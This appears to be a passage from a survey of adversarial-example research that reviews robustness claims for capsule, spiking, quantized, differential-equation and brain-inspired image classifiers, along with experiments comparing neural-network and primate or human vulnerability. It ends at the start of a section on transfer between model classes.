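An unusual component in a network can cause a gradient attack to miss the network's weaknesses, just as averaging over sampled weights can in a Bayesian network. Several designs looked robust when researchers first attacked them with methods made for convolutional networks. When later attacks dealt with the unusual component directly, some designs lost their apparent robustness and others kept a small advantage. The robustness of at least one design is still unresolved.

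### Capsule networks

A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector or matrix, rather than the single number an ordinary unit outputs. This output describes whether something is present and its pose, such as its position and orientation. Capsules that detect parts predict the pose of the whole. If a nose and a mouth imply the same pose for a face, that is good evidence of a face.

In the simpler version, part capsule $i$ outputs a vector $u_i$ and casts the vote $W_{ij}u_i$ for class $j$, where $W_{ij}$ is a learned matrix. A procedure called routing by agreement then decides how much each vote counts:

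1. Give each capsule's votes equal weight across the classes.
2. For each class, add up the weighted votes and shrink the sum to a length below 1.
3. Give more weight to votes that point in the same direction as this sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then use the length of each class's vector as its score.

Suppose a capsule votes for two classes. Its vote for the first class has a dot product of 2 with that class's vector, and its vote for the second has a dot product of 0 with the second class's vector. One round of routing raises the weight of the first vote from 0.5 to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88.

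*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) presented a capsule network that uses matrices instead of vectors and routes votes by searching for clusters. On photographs of toys in five classes, one-step and multi-step gradient attacks harmed this network much less than a convolutional one. At $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the one-step attack pushed the convolutional network's accuracy well below the 20% expected from guessing, while the capsule network's accuracy never fell below 20%.

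That floor may be a sign of gradient masking. Hinton and colleagues checked for vanishing gradients. The capsule network's gradient had fewer zeros than the convolutional network's, and its values were only about 100 times smaller, which makes no difference to an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. But the capsule network did not do noticeably better than a convolutional network against adversarial examples built on another convolutional network. A misleading gradient would explain both this result and the floor.

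*On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) compared capsule and convolutional networks with nearly equal accuracy. The table gives the average L2 length of successful perturbations for three of the paper's attacks, with the convolutional network first in each pair. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen label.

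| Data | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.07 / 2.02 | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 |
| SVHN | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 |

Michels and colleagues concluded that good attacks fool capsule networks as easily as convolutional ones. The table clearly supports this only for CIFAR-10. On the other three datasets, the best attack on the capsule network needed perturbations about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the best attack on the convolutional network. The true gap is probably smaller, because the best attack on the capsule network there was Carlini-Wagner, which had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, while DeepFool could produce any wrong label.

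Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that the rounds of routing were degrading the gradient. Their attack skips routing, computes the loss from the average of the votes for each class, and follows the gradient of that loss. They test the altered image on the complete network. The table gives percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent at L-infinity budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN.

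| Training and data | ResNet-18 | Capsules, attack through routing | Capsules, attack on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary, SVHN | 0.1 | 34.8 | 8.1 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Adversarial, SVHN | 36.1 | 33.4 | 30.4 |

After ordinary training, the capsule network was slightly more robust than the ResNet. Gu and colleagues did not conclude that the advantage was real, because the capsule network had more parameters and they expected better attacks to lower its accuracy further. After adversarial training, the capsule network was no more robust than the ResNet.

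### Detecting attacks by reconstruction

A capsule network can also learn to redraw the input from the capsule of the predicted class. If an attacker makes the network label a shoe as a bag, the redrawn image should look like a bag, and its difference from the input can reveal the attack. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed this test in *DARCCC*. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) set the threshold for this difference so that the test rejected 5% of ordinary images. On MNIST, projected gradient descent changed the capsule network's label for 99% of digits, and the detector caught all of these successful attacks.

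Qin and colleagues then designed an attack on their own detector. The attack first raises the classification error and then lowers the reconstruction error. On MNIST, 37.9% of attempts fooled the capsule network without detection, compared with 87.7% for a convolutional network with the same kind of detector. On Fashion-MNIST the rates were 75.5% and 86.0%, and on SVHN they were 97.5% and 99.5%. Many of the altered images resembled the target class, so some may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense.

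On Fashion-MNIST, the vote attack removed the capsule network's advantage over a comparable convolutional network. Gu and colleagues found that attacks through the routing evaded the capsule network's classifier and detector on 78.2% of attempts, while attacks on the votes evaded them on 86.1%. The rate for the convolutional network was 81.2%.

### Spiking networks

Units in a spiking network imitate biological neurons by sending brief all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. Each unit has a potential $V$ that accumulates its input:

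$$V(t+1) = \lambda V(t) + \sum_i w_i x_i(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is 1 if input $i$ spikes at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. When $V$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, the unit spikes and its potential drops. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the potential also leaks over time. Poisson coding turns each pixel into random spikes, which are more frequent for brighter pixels. Direct coding feeds in the pixel values themselves.

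Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* that coarse input coding and leaky units protect spiking networks. They compared ordinary networks with two spiking versions. The converted version keeps the ordinary network's weights and adjusts only the thresholds. The retrained version is the converted one after further training with spikes. The table gives percentage accuracy under seven steps of white-box projected gradient descent at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

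| Network and data | Ordinary | Converted | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

The retrained version gained two or three points on CIFAR-10 and lost about two on CIFAR-100. Its advantage reached 6.7 points against examples transferred from another ordinary network. Using 50 time steps instead of 150, which makes the input coding coarser, raised accuracy under a transferred one-step attack by about five points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Increasing the leak added three to six points under transferred attacks.

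The white-box figures depend on how the attacker gets a gradient. A spike is a step function, so its true slope is zero except at the threshold. Training replaces this slope with a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient, and Sharmin and colleagues reused the substitute for their attack. One of their results suggests that this worked poorly, since examples built on a second retrained spiking network left the target with 17.0% accuracy, while examples built on an ordinary network left it with 9.7%.

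*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) calls such evaluations naive and instead tries several surrogates on each image. In *Attacking the Spike* (2022), the choice of surrogate greatly changed the attack's success rate, and attacks using two of the surrogates fooled one spiking ResNet on ImageNet 100% of the time. The attack in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) flips input spikes at random whenever the whole gradient is zero.

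### Attacking the firing rate

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, designed an attack that follows the gradient of firing rates instead of differentiating individual spikes. They chose rates because shuffling the timing of every unit's spikes, while keeping the number the same, changed the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks by less than one percentage point. Nearly all the useful information was therefore in the rates.

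Suppose a unit has no leak and a threshold of 1, and each spike lowers its potential by 1. A constant input of 0.32 over ten steps adds up to 3.2, so the unit spikes three times. An input of 0.33 adds up to 3.3 and also produces three spikes, so the exact gradient is zero. But an input of 0.42 produces four spikes. Over this range the firing rate rises roughly in proportion to the input, and an attacker can use that overall slope instead.

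In a leaky unit with $\lambda$ = 0.9, a constant input $I$ can never raise the potential above $10I$, so a unit with a threshold of 1 never spikes if $I$ is below 0.1. Bu and colleagues assign a slope of 0.2 in this range so that the gradient can pass through. For Poisson coding, they differentiate the average number of spikes instead of the random spikes.

The rate attack was more effective than the usual surrogate attack and less sensitive to the units' settings. Bu and colleagues concluded that leaky units do not make rate-coded networks secure. Hao, Bu and colleagues later observed in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information* (2024) that spiking networks retain some timing information, which gives an attacker another signal to use.

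The attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts its surrogate gradient to the distribution of membrane potentials in the target network. It reached a 100% success rate on ImageNet without knowing which surrogate the network was trained with. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an undefended spiking VGG-11 kept only 5.92% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a one-step attack. The paper attributes this to units whose potentials lie close to the firing threshold, where a small change can add or remove a spike.

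*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that one family of undefended spiking ResNets was about as robust as several published defences. It attributes this to their sparse gradients, and reports measuring gradient norms to rule out gradient masking. That check seems insufficient, because a sign-based attack does not change pixels whose gradient is exactly zero. Sparse gradients therefore leave part of the perturbation budget unused, and the norm cannot show whether changing those pixels would have fooled the network. Attacks that use only the network's output scores would be more informative. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) uses one, Square Attack, alongside gradient attacks with several surrogates.

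Random input coding may still give a modest benefit. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Poisson coding is generally more robust than direct coding but noticeably less accurate on unaltered images.

### Binarized and quantized networks

A quantized network stores its numbers with only a few bits. A binarized network is the extreme case, in which the weights, and usually the units' outputs, can only be −1 or 1. This can cut memory use up to 32-fold, according to *BreakingBED* (2021). Researchers have studied attacks on these networks since at least *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017).

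Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that quantized networks appear robust because their gradients vanish. Dividing the scores by a suitable constant, called a temperature, restores the gradient without moving the decision boundary.

Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a score of 200 and the other a score of 80. Sums of many values of 1 and −1 easily reach this size. The usual cross-entropy loss turns the gap of 120 into a probability for the wrong label,

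$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{120}} \approx 8 \times 10^{-53}.$$

The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the gap multiplied by $-p$. If the gap changes at a rate of 5 for each of 784 pixels, each entry of the loss gradient has a size of about $4 \times 10^{-52}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds each entry to zero and projected gradient descent never changes the input.

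Dividing both scores by 100 reduces the gap to 1.2, raises $p$ to 0.23, and gives each gradient entry a size of about 0.012, so the attack can use the gradient's signs again. If the slopes stay the same, changing every pixel by 0.1 lowers the original gap by 784 × 0.1 × 5 = 392, from 120 to −272, and the label changes. The original network makes the same mistake, because dividing both scores by 100 does not change their order.

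With this repair, Gupta and Ajanthan achieved nearly perfect success rates against quantized networks. The repair also strengthened attacks on adversarially trained and full-precision networks. Croce and Hein had seen a similar failure in a network with very large scores, so saturation is not specific to low precision.

Scaling doesn't help with the step functions inside a binarized network, so an attacker still needs a substitute gradient, as in a spiking network. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) instead treats the attack as a combinatorial problem. The exact method of Tjeng and colleagues should also suit small binarized networks, since each unit has only two possible outputs.

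### Stabilized differential equations

Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input. A neural differential equation replaces these separate corrections with continuous motion, which a numerical solver follows for a fixed time. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed the motion so that perturbations would not grow:

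$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z).$$

Here $z$ is a second set of values, $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\gamma$ is a damping factor. Without $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, the motion is a rotation, which keeps the distance between any two points constant. Huang and colleagues proved stability for positive $\gamma$ but set $\gamma$ to zero in their experiments. The theorem guarantees that sufficiently small changes stay small, but it doesn't establish whether 8/255 is small enough.

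They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. One version used stabilized blocks throughout, and another replaced only the first layer of a ResNet. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | Same, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized throughout | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| Stabilized first layer | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
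| ResNet trained with TRADES | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

The network with one stabilized layer appeared more robust than the adversarially trained one under projected gradient descent, even with 1,000 steps, but the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

Huang and colleagues traced the illusion of robustness to solvers that adjust their step size to the input. Under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, larger networks trained with these solvers kept 58% to 71% accuracy, while those trained with fixed-step solvers fell to 0%.

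The solver may not be the whole explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also relies on gradients and succeeded. Both that attack and SPSA used score differences instead of cross-entropy, so a saturated loss may have contributed, as in quantized networks. Running projected gradient descent with each loss on the same trained network would help separate the two causes.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

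Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a curve for each connection, whereas an ordinary network learns weights and uses the same fixed curve in every unit. In 2025, *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks* described their robustness across architectures as largely unexplored.

*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) tested these networks with a broad set of gradient, transfer and score-based attacks, including AutoAttack with its default settings. These are sensible first tests, since the learned curves are normally smooth. But the attacks were designed for other networks, and a learned curve with flat stretches could hide gradients much as a saturated output does. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) offers a dedicated benchmark. It is still unsettled whether these networks are more or less robust than ordinary ones.

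### Architecture as a cause

Quantized networks and networks based on stabilized differential equations lost nearly all their apparent robustness when re-evaluated. Capsule networks and some spiking networks kept an advantage of a few points, which a better attack might remove. None of these results supports the idea that changing the architecture eliminates adversarial examples.

These re-evaluations are weaker evidence that architecture does not matter, because the unusual networks differed less from standard ones than they appear to. Gu and colleagues built their capsules on top of a ResNet-18, and the network with one stabilized layer was otherwise a ResNet. All of them also learned from the same few image datasets, so their vulnerability could come from the data, the training or the convolutional layers they shared.

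The converted spiking networks come closest to isolating the effect of architecture, because they keep an ordinary network's weights and change only the units. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy under attack was within half a percentage point of the original network's. Spiking alone therefore gave no measurable protection, and the small gains appeared only after more training with leaky units and fewer time steps.

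Adversarial training had a much larger effect than capsules did. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack by 39 points for the capsule network and 44 points for the ResNet, while the two architectures differed by less than five points with or without it.

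## Comparisons with biological vision

People still recognize the altered photographs that fool convolutional networks and vision transformers, so researchers often cite human vision as evidence that robust classification is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compare this to researchers' expectation that machines could recognize objects because brains can. If the brain resists some kind of adversarial example, a mechanism for resisting it must exist. But if the brain is vulnerable too, they suggest, it may be better to design systems that stay secure when one component makes mistakes.

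### Access, viewing time and image size

An attacker can know every weight of a network but can't get this kind of access to a brain, so attacks on people rely on transfer from networks. Transfer attacks can make a target look much more robust than it is, as they did for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

People also have more time to process an image. Most image classifiers process it once, in one direction, while a person can move their eyes and use the many feedback connections in the visual cortex. Experimenters can reduce this advantage by showing an image for less than a tenth of a second and then covering it with a random pattern.

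Image size matters because the same L-infinity budget allows a longer L2 perturbation on a larger image. A budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image and up to 6.1 on a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The image's size on the retina also matters, since people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze.

Human error is also hard to define, because the correct label usually comes from people. A person with unlimited time can therefore hardly get it wrong.

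### VOneNet

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks that predicted the neurons' responses better were also more accurate under very small perturbations, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

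They then built VOneNet, a convolutional network whose first block is a fixed model of V1. It processes an image in four stages:

1. Gabor filters respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation. With $u$ measured across the stripes and $v$ along them, each filter has the form

$$e^{-u^2/2\sigma_u^2 \,-\, v^2/2\sigma_v^2}\cos(2\pi f u + \phi).$$

   The settings come from measurements of real neurons, and training never changes them.

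2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which output zero when the filter's response is negative. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two responses are $A\cos\theta$ and $A\sin\theta$, their squares add up to $A^2$ wherever the stripes lie, so a complex cell detects a pattern without registering its exact position.

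3. Every unit receives Gaussian noise with a variance equal to its activity, because the spike counts of real neurons vary about that much. The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, larger than the signal.

4. An ordinary convolutional network, trained in the usual way, classifies the result.

The table compares three versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All values are percentages. The attack column shows average accuracy under projected gradient descent in three norms. The corruptions include blur, noise and bad weather.

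| Model | Unaltered | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| With the V1 block | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The V1 block nearly matched adversarial training with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. But the attacks were weak, with a maximum L-infinity budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Accuracy fell to zero as Dapello and colleagues increased the budget.

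### Filters and noise

Dapello and colleagues also trained versions of VOneNet with one part removed or changed. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the V1 block | White-box attacks | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | +0.1 |
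| Filter settings drawn evenly from the biological range | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Without noise, the network's accuracy under attack was about 20.5%, only four percentage points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Adding noise alone to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full block's improvement, measured over attacks and corruptions together. The filters seem to help mainly by making the noise more effective.

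Noise can make a network look robust by making the attacker's gradients unreliable, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step. When they switched the noise off after training, more than half of the gain in accuracy under attack remained. This favours a training-level explanation, in which training with noise must have made the later layers rely on more stable patterns. Resemblance to V1 can't be the whole cause, because the versions with and without noise predicted the responses of V1 neurons about equally well.

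*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) placed the V1 block in front of a small convolutional network and tested it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. The paper also tested replacing the block with a scattering transform, a fixed set of wavelet filters that uses no biological measurements. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
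|---|---|---|---|
| V1 block | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 block without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Based on the lower score in each row, the V1 block did slightly worse than guessing. The wavelets did about twice as well, but still worse than adversarial training. AutoAttack was the weaker attack on both noisy models, so an evaluator who used it alone would have ranked them above the adversarially trained network.

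*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) proposes that noise helps by making a network's internal representations of clean and attacked inputs overlap, so later layers have to treat them alike. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A later model in this line, described in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), leaves the noise out.

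### Saturated units

In an earlier paper, *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) argued that dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, behave like switches, which keeps the neuron from adding up many tiny changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to this kind of addition.

Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks with a penalty that pushes every unit towards the flat parts of its response curve, where a small change in input has almost no effect. On MNIST, under the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon$ = 0.25, a saturated network with sigmoid units (whose output levels off at 0 and 1) kept 94.4% accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 81.7% for an adversarially trained one. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.5%.

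Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, replied within weeks. They trained their own saturated networks and found that for 97.9% of images, every entry of the computed gradient was exactly zero, so the attack left those images unchanged. They then made the sigmoid curves less steep while computing the gradient and tested the resulting images on the original network, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. For a ReLU network, scaling down the final scores had a similar effect, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

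Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. They also did not test a convolutional version. But Gupta and Ajanthan later found the same failure in quantized networks, and resisting a one-step attack on MNIST was weak evidence of robustness to begin with.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The human eye makes tiny involuntary movements and sees objects at many levels of blur. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) imitated this by giving a ResNet-152 four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. Each copy also gets random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour.

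They had also noticed that an attack that makes the whole network call a dog a car often leaves the intermediate layers still favouring "dog". They therefore trained a classifier on each of several layers and combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each label's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
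3. Use each label's third-highest score across the layers as its final score.

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model, one or two layers with extreme scores can't determine the output. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes a person could recognize as parts of the target class, and took this as a further sign of robustness.

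In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the published code and found that both its randomness and CrossMax masked the gradients. They built adversarial examples on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then transferred them to the full model. The table shows the model's accuracy on 100 test images after each addition to the attack.

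| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Fort discovered a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation that allowed perturbations ten times too large. The figures above come from the corrected version. The larger and adversarially trained models, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported up to 78% on CIFAR-10, were not public, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them. Their results still show that recognizable perturbations do not guarantee robustness.

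### Training on brain recordings

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity instead of designing a front end by hand. In a 2019 experiment described by Dapello and colleagues, Li and colleagues pushed a network's representations towards those of mouse V1, which made the network more robust to noise and white-box attacks on greyscale CIFAR images. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a similar method that trains one network on both ImageNet and macaque V1 recordings. The resulting network focuses more on the salient parts of an image. It is hard to tell from such experiments how much of the effect comes from the information in the recordings and how much from adding an extra constraint to training.

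If brain-like representations cause robustness, robust networks might also be more brain-like, but the evidence is mixed. Dapello and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than any ordinary network they tested. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained ImageNet models were no more similar than ordinary models to two later visual areas of the macaque, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Adversarial training had still changed their representations, making them less similar to those of the ordinary models.

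### Attacks on monkey neurons

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured the sensitivity of neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, which plays a central part in recognizing objects. Each site picks up several neurons. For site $i$, with response $r_i$, they defined sensitivity as

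$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon}|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's response across unaltered images. The division makes neurons comparable with units in a network.

Researchers can't compute a biological neuron's gradient, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of the recording sites. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, built perturbations to change each site's response as much as possible, and showed them to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each. They then retrained the model on the recorded responses and repeated the process over six days. At an L2 budget of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold from the second day to the sixth.

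The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap with the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because the attack on the networks used exact gradients while the attack on the neurons used an imperfect model.

Some of these perturbations were nearly invisible. At a budget of 1, which is less than the change from turning one pixel from black to white, people judging whether two images differed were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a budget of about 4 on average, an image from a site's least preferred category could produce as strong a response as one from its most preferred category. At a budget of 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most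 preferred categories.

Guo and colleagues' result weakens the assumption that copying the brain's representations would make a network robust. It doesn't show that the monkey misidentified anything. Each perturbation targeted a single site, while recognition depends on many neurons, whose errors may cancel. Guo and colleagues suggest that some later process may correct the errors, or that primate vision is less robust than it seems.

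### Effects on people

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on pairs of categories such as cats and dogs. They gave each of ten convolutional networks an added layer that blurs images as the retina does, then built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations had an L-infinity budget of 32/255, large enough to be plainly visible. Each image appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. As a control, participants also saw images with the same perturbations turned upside down, which barely affect networks.

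Most participants made more errors on the adversarial images than on the controls: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports effect sizes for an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points, and Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.66.

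In another test, Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures that were neither cats nor dogs, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the category the picture had been altered towards more often than chance, which rules out the explanation that perturbations merely degrade the image.

Large perturbations may still hide useful parts of an image. Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to classify cats and dogs, and the participants still made slightly more errors on adversarial images (13.5%) than on controls (8.9%). Guo and colleagues raise a stronger objection to large budgets, which is that an attacker with an L2 budget above 20 can paste in an object from another category. They put the 32/255 budget at an L2 length of 48.7. The objection also applies to *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image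 manipulation* (2020), whose perturbations had L2 lengths of 21 to 43.

Veerabadran and colleagues answered part of this objection by testing budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale with no time limit. In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like one. At a budget of 2, they made the choice the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network the attacker had not used. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, Cohen's d at this budget was between 0.18 and 0.20. The effect grew with the budget.

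A 52% preference is a much smaller effect than a classification error, and people asked to label single images made few mistakes even at a budget of 16. Perturbations built on convolutional networks and on transformers both influenced people, so Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images rather than to a particular architecture. This fits the data-level explanation of adversarial examples, though people rely on such patterns far less than networks do. When people compared the two kinds of perturbation, they preferred images with the transformer-based ones (d = 0.91), perhaps because those followed edges more closely.

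Other studies of whether people agree with networks have given conflicting results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people could often anticipate the label a machine would give, even for images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that this agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. Many of these images were obviously artificial, so they provide little evidence about small perturbations.

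### Human-like categories

Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable near ordinary photographs, but it doesn't determine where the boundaries between categories should lie farther away. Reznik and colleagues examined those boundaries using the four adversarially trained ImageNet models whose benchmark scores they had confirmed. They searched an image generator for pictures that one model confidently put in category A and another in category B. The search minimized

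$$-\log f_1(A\,|\,x) - \log f_2(B\,|\,x),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two models' probabilities. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere.

Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each. On pictures designed to make a model disagree with another model, the models agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

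The models' average had to be about 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two models in dispute. But the result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A model with human-like categories could have stood out, since such a model agreed with people at least 85.5% of the time in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues.

Models that were not used to create the pictures give a better measure of the general gap between models and people. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, which is well above chance, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

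Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary models, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training makes models agree more with people. They cite earlier research on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with an adversarially trained model over an ordinary one, which suggests that it helps to some extent. Among the 17 robust models, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree significantly more with people, but 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

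## Measurements of attack transfer between model classes

The attacks on people relied on adversarial examples transferring from neural networks to humans. Researchers can also measure transfer between different kinds of model to test whether they make the same mistakes, as would be expected if the vulnerability comes from the data.

### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the target's error, or its accuracy, on adversarial examples built against the source. The diagonal cells give the results of direct attacks, in which the source and target are the same model.

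A high error rate on attacked inputs doesn't prove transfer, because the target model may also make many errors on unaltered inputs. In one study below, a random forest recognizes 49% of positive cases before an attack built on another model and 47% after it. The target may also be sensitive to any change as large as the attack's, so a fair test includes random changes of equal size.

Comparisons of transfer from different source models should use equally strong attacks. Suppose the source model's decision boundary is 1.0 from an input and the target model's is 1.3 away in the same direction. A perturbation of length 1.05 in that direction fools only the source, while one of length 1.5 fools both. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the source will therefore seem to transfer poorly.

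Measured transfer also depends on which examples a study counts. The fooling rate covers only examples that fool the source model. If a table cell covers every example instead, attacks crafted on a source that resists them will appear to transfer poorly, because many of those examples fool no model.

### Five classifiers trained on MNIST

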